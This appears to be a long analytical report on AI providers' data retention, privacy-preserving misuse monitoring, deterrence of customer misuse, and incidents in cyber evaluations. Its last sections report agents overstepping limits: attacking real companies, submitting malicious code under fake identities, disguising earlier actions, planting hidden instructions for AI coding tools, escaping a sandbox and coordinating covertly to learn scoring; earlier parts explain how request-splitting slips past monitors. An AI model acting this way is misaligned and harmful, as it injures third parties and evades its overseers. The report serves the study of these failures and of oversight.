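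Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters a less obvious hypothetical case, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The attackers' software could use those credentials in a later session, but a provider with zero retention would have had no record of the session in which they were stolen.

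How long a provider needs to keep records is less clear. Anthropic keeps usage records for its strongest models for 30 days, but Help Net Security points out that the company has never argued that detection requires 30 days. Suppose the attacker who split a break-in into twenty routine requests sent one every ten days. A 30-day window would hold about three of them at a time, and the job would take more than six months. The attacker would lose most of the speed that makes an agent useful, so a short window still has some value against patient attackers.

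### Why banks, hospitals and law firms object

A law firm's prompts may contain privileged material, a bank's may contain information that could move a share price, and a drug company's may contain reports of side effects. Rules often govern who may see such information. Anthropic found that many of these customers accepted the case for human review but wanted their own staff, who already have the training and clearance, to do it. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may also have to notify all its own customers and update their contracts.

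Stored records can also reach people neither side intended. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that a court in The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect zero-retention customers because the company had never kept their data. Zero retention also leaves no stored records for someone who breaks into a provider's servers to steal.

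These objections come from customers with no apparent wish to misuse a model, so a request for zero retention is very weak evidence of bad intent. If a provider refused all such requests, most of the customers it lost would be hospitals and banks.

### From the June rule to the November beta

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 prompts and replies for 30 days. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is generally available, while Mythos is available only to approved partners. Anthropic calls them Covered Models, meaning models whose abilities create a higher risk of misuse, and has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each to the category.

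The retention rule applied on every cloud platform and overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) noted that customers could not opt out, although they could keep zero retention with older Claude models. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. If an automatic system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records their access. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days but may keep flagged material for up to two years.

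This was normal for ordinary business customers, since OpenAI also keeps logs for up to 30 days by default and requires approval for zero retention. The change hurt customers who already had an exemption. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, would not run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic admitted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule and that it could damage the company's business, especially if competitors did not follow.

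OpenAI did not follow. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presented the system as a way to keep offering zero retention. Bloomberg reported on 20 August that Anthropic was planning to soften its own rule.

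Anthropic announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, the same day as a new version of Fable. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the new safeguards as a way to match the protection of zero retention while policing malicious use. Until the safeguards were ready, eligible customers could use Fable with true zero retention for internal applications. Competition probably affected the timing, but the work must have started well before OpenAI's preview, because Anthropic had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important globally.

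Both systems have now reached some customers. OpenAI started a phased rollout to API customers on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. OpenAI had promised a technical paper that month and now refers customers to an appendix of it. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that Anthropic's enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic's system is in public beta for eligible organisations on its own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow.

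### How the two systems would handle a stolen key

Suppose a thief copies a bank's API key and uses it to attack another company overnight.

In OpenAI's system, a classifier checks each of the thief's requests as it arrives. If the classifier flags a request for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the bank's cloud storage. The bank must keep the record there for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where the record is but no copy of it. OpenAI's automated system can later read the record alongside related ones. If they form a suspicious pattern, the bank gets a full alert and OpenAI gets only a category and a severity level.

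With Anthropic's system, the bank keeps its prompts and replies in its own cloud storage. Automated monitoring examines a rolling window of them for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials, among other things. When it finds something, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies. The bank's security team can collect the case from storage or feed it into its existing alert-tracking software, then look up the conversations in the bank's own records.

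| | OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The customer's cloud storage, or OpenAI's storage under a separate option | The customer's cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses to |
| What the automated system reads | Prompts and replies that a classifier or sampling rule selected | A rolling window of prompts and replies |
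| Who runs that system | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud |
| What the customer receives | A full alert | A Safety Case |
| What the provider receives | A category and a severity level | Nothing that Anthropic's announcement mentions |
| Who can respond | The customer, or OpenAI on the strength of the signal | The customer; Anthropic's checks on single requests continue |

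In August, before Anthropic announced its system, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. Judging by the published descriptions, it may now receive even less than OpenAI, which receives at least a label.

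OpenAI's system could miss a pattern spread across several requests because of what it stores. The twenty requests that add up to a break-in all look routine, so a classifier examining them one at a time may refer none of them, and the search for patterns would then depend on random sampling. If the system sampled one request in 20, a rate invented for illustration, it would have only about a 26% chance of catching two or more of the twenty and almost no chance of catching them all. OpenAI could reduce the problem by having the classifier refer anything even slightly unusual, but it would then have to store more. Anthropic's system doesn't appear to have this limitation.

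Both companies promise that their staff can't read the content, but this doesn't rule out their software reading it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes this objection and adds that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, describes some of the tools that might settle the matter: confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's operator can't inspect, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining problems. Updates are a problem because a customer who has checked the monitoring software would have to check it again after each one.

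For the bank, either system is a clear improvement on zero retention without monitoring. Its staff can see that no employee made the requests and cancel the key, and they have good reason to do so quickly. Either system also helps against a rogue employee, unless that employee is the one who reads the alerts. If the theft happens at midnight, the alert may still wait until morning, because the bank now has to provide the staff to answer it.

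### When the customer is the wrongdoer

If the owner of the penetration-testing firm is the attacker, the alert goes to him. He already knows what his agent did, so he learns only that the monitoring detected it, and he can change his method and try again. If no one else receives the alert, he can also use the system to find out which patterns trigger it. Detection deters people by exposing them to someone who can punish them, so an alert that only the owner sees does not deter him.

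OpenAI can reply that it also receives the category and severity, and that it can act on these without reading anything. How much this helps depends on the customer, and it helps least with the customers that have the most freedom to attack systems. A severe cyberattack alert from a hospital probably means that something has gone wrong, but one from a penetration-testing firm may just mean that the firm is doing its normal work. If OpenAI had 1,000 such firms as customers, five of them criminal, and all of them regularly set off severe alerts, it could not pick out the five from the category and severity alone.

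OpenAI can ask a customer whose activity looks suspicious for an explanation, and a customer appealing a decision can choose to share the content. But a refusal is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because even an innocent law firm, for example, may have no right to hand over privileged documents.

More usefully, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models from a particular customer if it reasonably needs to do so to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. It can then keep the conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them. This works well against a customer who keeps setting off alerts. However, OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, so the owner of the firm would know when to stop or switch providers. Withdrawing zero retention also can't recover the content of a finished attack, unless the owner still has the records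 and agrees to hand them over.

Real-time blocking continues whatever the customer's retention settings. It should stop an agent that openly asks for ransomware, but it does little against a series of routine steps, and providers have lifted some of the blocks for customers in trusted-access programmes. Providers can also withdraw access. Anthropic says it may modify or withdraw the temporary zero-retention arrangement, including in response to misuse. It still needs a reason to suspect the customer, and if only that customer sees the results of its monitoring, the reason may have to come from a victim or the police.

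The best reply may be that a criminal is unlikely to get this much privacy. Organisations have to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying does not guarantee access. The customers that helped design the system include Wells Fargo, Visa and Mastercard, which have far more to lose from an attack than to gain. This is a reasonable way to decide who gets this privacy, but it relies on admitting the right customers, so the provider's initial checks matter more when it can read less afterwards.

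It is also harder to apply when the customer sells a product to others. Anthropic lets some products built on Claude extend temporary zero retention to their own eligible business customers, and it is working on similar support for the new system. Cognition, which sells autonomous coding agents, welcomed the plan, saying that customer data and identities would always stay with Cognition. That appeals to Cognition's customers, but if one of them misused an agent, Anthropic would depend on Cognition to notice and to identify the customer.

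Sending alerts to the customer improves accountability by making it harder for the company to claim ignorance. OpenAI's terms for trusted access require companies to report suspected misuse, which gives them some incentive not to look for it. But if a victim later traces an attack to a company that received an alert, its lawyers will have to explain why nobody acted on a warning that arrived weeks earlier. That might worry a company with managers, insurers and a reputation, though it would hardly worry an owner who ordered the attack.

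Customers can also affect how much of their usage record the provider keeps by choosing how to run their agents. OpenAI lists its hosted agents service as ineligible for zero retention, but the basic interface that a customer's own scaffold would call is eligible. A customer who wants no lasting record at the provider therefore has a reason to build its own agent, and the provider then also lacks the session log that a hosted service would keep.

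### Stored records as a condition of trusted access

Anthropic's rules mostly require more monitoring of customers who have passed stricter checks, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't consider vetting enough to restrain a customer. For example, vetted members of its Cyber Verification Program must normally let people review the automatic warnings about them, which requires stored data.

Anthropic's treatment of Mythos supports the same conclusion. The temporary zero-retention offer listed Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which any business can buy, but none of the Mythos models, which only approved partners can use. Anthropic hasn't explained the difference. The most likely reason is that Mythos has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic relies more on spotting misuse afterwards. If so, Anthropic will remove some blocks for customers with good credentials, but only if it can keep a record of what they do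 instead.

The exemption of some Bedrock customers from the retention rules looks like a stopgap for organisations that Anthropic already trusted, not a judgement that verified customers don't need monitoring.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could change the condition's effect. According to Bonifacic's headline, the softer policy covers Mythos as well as Fable. The beta includes Bedrock, where other customers have been waiting for it so that they can join the Cyber Verification Program. If a testing firm joins by that route and opts for fully automated review, its agents will leave a record that is stored for about 30 days, but the firm's own staff will review the warnings. Anthropic would have to rely on the firm to report what they found.

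## Whether accountability deters a known customer

A firm that reviews its own agents' warnings can keep quiet about them. What the firm stands to lose partly determines whether it does so, and whether it misuses the model in the first place. The fourth claim in the case for deterrence is that getting caught has consequences the customer fears.

### When misuse stops paying

The simplest model of deterrence compares a gain with a risk. A customer has reason to hold back when the chance of being caught and identified, multiplied by the loss that follows, exceeds the gain:

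chance × loss > gain

Suppose the penetration-testing firm could make $50,000 by having its agent steal a competitor's client list. If somebody traced the theft to the firm, it would lose $2,000,000 in contracts, legal costs and future work. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected loss is $100,000, which exceeds the gain. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $20,000 and the theft pays. The break-even chance is $50,000 ÷ $2,000,000, or 2.5%.

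Someone who signed up with a borrowed identity might have the same opportunity. Getting caught would cost them about $500 for a new account and new papers.

| Customer | Loss if caught | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established firm | $2,000,000 | $20,000: theft pays | $100,000: theft doesn't pay | $2,000,000: theft doesn't pay |
| Throwaway identity | $500 | $5: theft pays | $25: theft pays | $500: theft still pays |

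An identity check raises what the customer loses if caught, because the penalty falls on a business instead of a disposable account. Visibility into the agent's actions raises the chance of being caught. The expected penalty is the product of the two, so it is very small both for a verified firm that nobody watches and for a closely watched customer who can abandon the account. Monitoring may still stop the second customer's agent before it reaches the client list, but it does so by removing the customer's gain rather than by raising the expected penalty.

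Agents make deterrence harder by making attacks more profitable. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report argues that autonomy reduces the labour and skill an attack requires while leaving the payoff largely unchanged. Suppose the client list is worth $60,000 and stealing it used to take $50,000 of skilled work. The profit was $10,000, so a 0.5% chance of being caught and losing $2,000,000 was enough to cancel it out. If an agent does the job for $10,000, the profit rises to $50,000, and the chance of being caught has to be five times as high, or 2.5%, to deter the same theft.

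The model treats the firm as a single person, but an employee who wants a bonus may gain from a reckless job while the owners bear most of the loss. A firm close to bankruptcy doesn't have $2,000,000 to lose, and a cautious firm might hold back at well under 2.5% because it can't risk ruin.

### Certainty and severity

In the model, doubling the chance of getting caught has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Research on crime suggests that people don't respond equally to the two. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence* and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

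The evidence that harsher punishment deters crime is patchy. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people who had been tried for a second such offence but convicted of a lesser one. The imprisonment probably cost far more than the crime it prevented would have. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Offending in Florida barely changed when people turned 18 and became liable to adult penalties. In a national survey, young men who reached adulthood raised their estimate of the chance of going to jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but the crimes they reported committing showed no convincing change.

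More police, however, consistently reduced crime. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, roughly doubling patrols at the places with the most crime cut total calls about crime by 6% to 13%. *Deterrence* (2013), Nagin's earlier review for economists, also found that police presence reduced crime more consistently than lengthening already long sentences did.

*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of this research, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". A provider would still be wrong to stop asking for passports and spend its money on monitoring instead. In one of the experiments that Nagin reviewed, people paid overdue fines when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, and certainty worked there because an unpleasant consequence was certain to follow.

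Nagin also argues that raising a penalty deters less the higher the penalty already is. By that argument, an identity check that raises a customer's possible loss from $500 to $2,000,000 should deter much more than tripling the penalty for a firm that already faces ruin, which is closer to lengthening a 20-year sentence.

Identification is also part of what criminologists mean by apprehension. Police who arrest a burglar generally know who he is, and his family and employer may find out. Nagin suggests that arrest itself deters partly because of this informal punishment. A provider that closes an account opened in a stranger's name has not apprehended anyone in this sense, because it still does not know who used the account.

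Most of this research concerns street crime, and AI misuse may respond differently. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed less. Misuse of an AI account is more like fraud, since it happens where no patrol would have interrupted it. Nagin attributes most of the deterrent effect of policing to officers who act as "sentinels", whose presence makes a crime look too risky to attempt. He finds only limited evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others. A provider's nearest equivalent to a sentinel is probably a safeguard that interrupts the agent during the attack, while banning the account a week later is closer to catching an offender afterwards.

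### South Korea's real-name law

The closest natural experiment on identity checks concerns rude online comments. In July 2007 South Korea began requiring websites with more than 300,000 daily visitors to verify the identity of anyone who posted. Users proved who they were with a national registration number, but most sites still let them post under a nickname. An AI provider's check is much the same, because the company holds a real name that other people don't see. Online libel could bring three years in prison or a fine of about $20,000.

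In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim compared two large political forums before and after the law. People used nicknames on one and already used their real names on the other. Cho and Kim searched the posts for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions in the 60 days and six months before and after the change, and used the same periods a year earlier as a control. The proportion of abusive posts fell on the nickname forum but not on the real-name forum, as one would expect if identification made the difference. Participation did not fall.

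However, the improvement came from frequent posters, while occasional posters swore about as much as before. This fits the deterrence model if frequent posters had more to lose, such as a recognised nickname that was hard to replace. They may also just have been more likely to know about the law. Most large Korean sites already verified users at sign-up, so the law may have changed people's beliefs about being traced more than the sites' ability to trace them. A search for fixed words would also miss posters who switched to other insults, making their behaviour appear to have improved.

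A later study, *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015), found the opposite. It examined comments on 26 news sites during the 2012 election campaign, when the law was about to lapse and some sites had stopped checking identities. Compulsory verification increased abusive comments. Abuse was lower when people chose to log in through a social-media account, which showed other readers who they were. Other differences could explain both results, because sites decided for themselves whether to stop checking, and people willing to comment under their own profile may be more polite anyway.

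South Korea's law requiring real names online reduced malicious comments by only 0.9%, according to a study by the country's own regulator (Poynter, 2012). Poynter also reported that hackers had inundated Korean sites, presumably to steal users' identities. The Constitutional Court struck down the law in August 2012. The judges unanimously held that it discouraged people from voicing dissent because they feared punishment (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*).

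If the judges were right, the law did deter people, but some of the people it deterred were lawful critics. An AI provider could have the same problem. A respectable security researcher might avoid legitimate work that looks alarming, while a criminal with a borrowed passport carries on. Greater visibility can also deter legitimate activity. Kim, Han and Jiang (2023), in *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors*, studied a website that began showing each user's past comments, and found that malicious comments fell, but so did every other kind.

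These results are a reason not to expect a name on file to deter much by itself. They are weaker evidence about firms. People often write insults in a moment of anger and rarely face prosecution for them, whereas breaking into a network takes some planning, which leaves more time to think about the consequences.

### What has happened to people who were caught

Anthropic has published more than most providers about the misuse it finds. Its *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators usually examine suspicious activity, work out who is responsible "where the evidence allows", ban the accounts and share what they learned. As with the distillation campaigns, the customer's file may do little to help them identify who is responsible.

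| Case | How Anthropic found it | What it learned about who was responsible | What followed beyond a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse | Automatic safeguards and investigators | The published data are anonymous | Better detection and shared technical findings |
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Sustained activity triggered detection | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Warnings to authorities, industry and some victims |
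| Hacking operation in Changsha, China | Anthropic doesn't say | Two members were computing students | Extra monitoring |
| Network of about 70 fake news sites | An investigation into influence operations | LKM, a French advertising agency | Public naming and evidence for other companies |
| Election-manipulation platform for Malaysia | Internal detection | Clear links to BBS Bilisim, an Istanbul technology company | Public naming and published technical evidence |
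| Platform serving virus researchers | A classifier blocked a grant application | Its customers included civilian and military researchers | Partners took down its relay networks |

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed the largest set of accounts, 832 that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They rated 33% as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. They read this rise as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

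The study by Guru and colleagues does not show that bans failed to deter anyone. They chose Claude accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample doesn't represent all misuse. Two-thirds of the accounts had been used to develop malware, which is easier to recognise than an authorised tester straying onto the wrong network. The study period also ended before Anthropic's photo ID checks began, and they do not report how many account holders had proved their identity in any other way.

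Anthropic's September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and gives more detail about the people involved. Operators working for Iranian state propaganda bodies hid their location behind foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude their institutions and job titles. The research group All Eyes On Wagner tipped off Anthropic about a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI about repeat offending on its platform led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya.

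Bans had mixed effects. The operator of the virus-research platform returned within days and was soon using subscriptions registered to new identities. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Closing the account ended Claude's part in the design work, but the finished system ran on local models and kept working.

Anthropic mentions no arrest, prosecution or lawsuit in any of these cases. There may have been some that it doesn't know about or isn't free to disclose, and criminal investigations often take longer than a few months. Still, a customer who read the report to judge the likely consequences of misuse would see a good chance of losing some accounts, a smaller chance of public embarrassment and little sign of anything worse.

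Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment is the product of several probabilities. Suppose a provider detects 40% of thefts like the one in the example, traces half of those to the right firm, and one traced case in ten leads to a serious penalty. The chance of a serious penalty is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2%, which is below the 2.5% that would deter the firm. These numbers are invented, but they show how a provider could be fairly good at detection and still deter nobody. If one traced case in five led to a serious penalty, the chance would be 4%, enough to deter the firm without better monitoring.

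The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is a better argument for checking identities. The operators only had to type into a prompt that they worked for security firms. Registering a company and finding real clients would have taken time, though a state could probably do both.

There were also people to hold responsible. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but human operators chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to attack and decided which data to take. In one example, they spent between two and ten minutes reviewing up to four hours of the agent's work. That gave them time to reconsider, but the state backing them presumably wanted them to go ahead.

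### Counting the people who held back

A list of banned accounts includes only people whom the threat of a ban didn't deter. Suppose 1,000 customers are tempted to misuse a model. In one case, accountability deters 900 of them and the provider catches 40 of the remaining 100. In another, it deters none and the provider catches 40 of the 1,000. Both lists have 40 names, so the length of the list doesn't show how many customers were deterred. Nagin makes the same objection to judging police by arrests per reported crime, because that figure leaves out the opportunities for crime that people thought too risky to take.

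A comparison of verified and unverified customers would help, but neither Guru and colleagues nor Anthropic's threat reports provide one. The closest substitute is a difference between models in the September report. Its misuse cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos. Only approved partners can use Mythos, so at first this seems to show that vetting works.

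But Fable is on general sale and has a nearly identical record, so vetting can't be the whole explanation. Fable's stronger safeguards are a likely reason for its record, and it had been available for only about three months when the reporting period ended. Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview also began with only about 52 vetted organisations. If one in 1,000 such organisations would misuse the model, the chance of finding no misuse among 52 would be about 95% even if vetting had no effect.

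To compare misuse by customers who have and haven't passed an identity check, a study would need the number of active accounts in each group, how much they used the model, and how many cases of misuse investigators confirmed. The provider would also have to search both groups equally hard. Customers in trusted-access programmes face fewer blocks and often more human review, so a raw count could make them look worse only because reviewers watched them more closely. Reviewers could instead examine a random sample from each group without knowing which customers had been checked.

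Verified customers might behave better only because dishonest people refused to hand over a passport. To separate deterrence from screening, a provider could choose existing customers at random, ask half of them for ID now and the other half six months later, and compare how those who eventually passed behaved during those six months. Anyone who quit when asked would count as screened out. If the customers asked first behaved better than those still waiting to be asked, that would be evidence of deterrence.

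A test comparing verified and unverified accounts would need large groups. If one account in 10,000 misused the model and verification halved that rate, two groups of 100,000 would produce about ten cases and five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a million accounts in each group, the expected counts would be 100 and 50, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance. The largest providers could probably run such a test among ordinary customers, but not among the far fewer firms permitted to build attack tools.

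### Who has something to lose

Until somebody runs that test, the best guide is what different customers stand to lose.

Accountability is most likely to deter established firms, because they have the most to lose and often employ people to manage that risk. Strict admission rules help select such firms, even if the documents applicants submit reveal nothing about their intentions.

But a registered company doesn't necessarily have an honest business to protect. Anthropic found that the network of LKM, an advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles under the names of invented journalists. Journalists exposed S2T, a surveillance vendor, in 2023, and three years later Anthropic banned an account that was building a similar product for it. Publicity may even bring in customers for a company that sells surveillance.

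The expected loss also depends on the offence. Breaking into a network is a crime in most countries, so a security firm that did it could lose its business, and its directors could go to prison. Running fake news sites may only break the provider's rules, and the penalty would then be losing the account.

An honest professional record doesn't guarantee good conduct either. One attacker linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic accepts public credit for finding a software flaw as evidence that an applicant does genuine security work.

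The effect of accountability varies more among individuals than among firms. A security researcher who has verified a real name, lives where the police investigate computer crime and hopes to keep working in the field may have more to fear than a company director protected by limited liability. Accountability has little effect on people who can discard the identity. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. A Russian-speaking criminal group automated the identity checks on other online services and stored the verified accounts for later use. It also sent victims through a genuine identity check on a copied website and captured the logged-in session, so the name on file belonged to the victim, who had the most to lose.

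Knowing a customer's real name may do little to deter someone working for a foreign government. Anthropic identified two of the Changsha operators as undergraduates, knew what they were studying, and found that one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Being caught may not have hurt that application. Sanctions and criminal charges are less likely to deter someone who never plans to travel and whose own government approves of the work.

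Blocking the work can still affect people whom a penalty can't reach. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher in a country it doesn't serve was using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic doesn't accuse the researcher of intending harm. The researcher had used US servers and an automatically generated username to hide, so the threat of a ban did not deter them. But Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, and all the exchanges were with two of its weakest, which it estimates gave only limited help.

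## When the customer is known and the agent still oversteps

The threat of a penalty also can't stop harm that the person facing the penalty never intended. The fifth claim in the case for deterrence is that a party that fears the consequences can control its agents. In the summer of 2026, a British government institute, Anthropic, and OpenAI each discovered that its agents had attacked strangers, even though all three operators had a great deal to lose.

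### The UK institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking challenge on two simulated company networks, for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

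AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, which it could do only because the providers treated it as a trusted testing partner. Few customers would have better credentials than AISI. Trusted-access programmes similarly lift some blocks for customers whose identity and purpose the provider accepts.

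In the worst run, Mythos 5 began by following AISI's rules, which banned some hacking methods. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* that the model changed course when its first attempts to break in failed. It found that a server on the simulated network sometimes contacted GitHub, the website where programmers share code. It then wrote malicious code for a real GitHub project, expecting the server to download it, and submitted the code from a new account.

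The project's maintainer rejected the code change. Mythos 5 rewrote the code and used fake identities to press for approval. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages containing harmful files and planted hidden instructions aimed at AI coding tools. One agent left notes on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents in the test found and used them.

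Nobody at AISI had asked for any of this. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior". It poses a problem for deterrence because the person who gave the agent its task would face the penalty.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and found the malicious submission. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

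The response was fast, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, about three days earlier. The worst run may also have ended without AISI's intervention. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by Deutscher, wrote that it ended when Mythos 5 used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process, while still pressuring the maintainers. The maintainer's refusal kept the malicious code out of the project. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that several cases had come close to causing it.

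AISI appears to have noticed the attack before either provider did. It credits its own security team, and neither its account nor Anthropic's mentions a warning from a provider. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, Anthropic said it looked forward to working with AISI "to learn more about this incident", which suggests that its own monitoring had not caught the attack.

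Anthropic couldn't have seen the Tor traffic, which left from AISI's machines. But Anthropic's model had written every tool call, including those that created the fake accounts, so the evidence passed through the company's systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For most of them, it had only run automated reviews afterwards on a sample of the records.

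### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own five days before AISI's report came out. It had started looking because OpenAI announced on 21 July that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

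All three took place in test environments belonging to Irregular, an evaluation firm that Anthropic already worked with. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional target, so in four runs it attacked the company, taking passwords and gaining access to several hundred rows of live data. In another test, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system was unrelated to the exercise.

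In the third incident, Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's programmers to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used passwords stolen from the scanner to get further into the company's systems. No one had told it to attack that company, and it did not know the company existed when it published the package.

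Anthropic began the search on a Thursday, identified the three incidents the next day and notified the victims on the following Monday. It could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, which had happened in January and which the July search had missed. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Although Anthropic owned the model, knew its partner and could read every word, it took about seven months to discover one of the break-ins.

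### OpenAI as both provider and operator

OpenAI was both provider and operator when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so there was no customer to verify. According to Anthropic's summary of the case, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment, then reached Hugging Face's live systems.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI had good reason to want its agents to stay where it had put them, but that didn't affect what earned an agent a high score.

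| Incident | Who ran the agents | How they reached the internet | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's test | AISI, a trusted partner of both providers | AISI had allowed it | AISI's security team |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, in Irregular's environments | Access left on by mistake | Anthropic, months later in some cases |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Through a flaw in the sealed environment | Hugging Face and, separately, OpenAI |

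Irregular also found a case in which OpenAI's models, mistakenly given internet access, broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company. A source told Axios that the companies hadn't fully agreed on test procedures. Each company knew who the other was, but that didn't help them notice that they disagreed about whether the models should have internet access.

### Telling the agent that its target is real

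An honest owner controls an agent partly through what the agent is told. Two sets of follow-up experiments show how far that control goes.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They replaced the agent's earlier conversation with a summary, to which they added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

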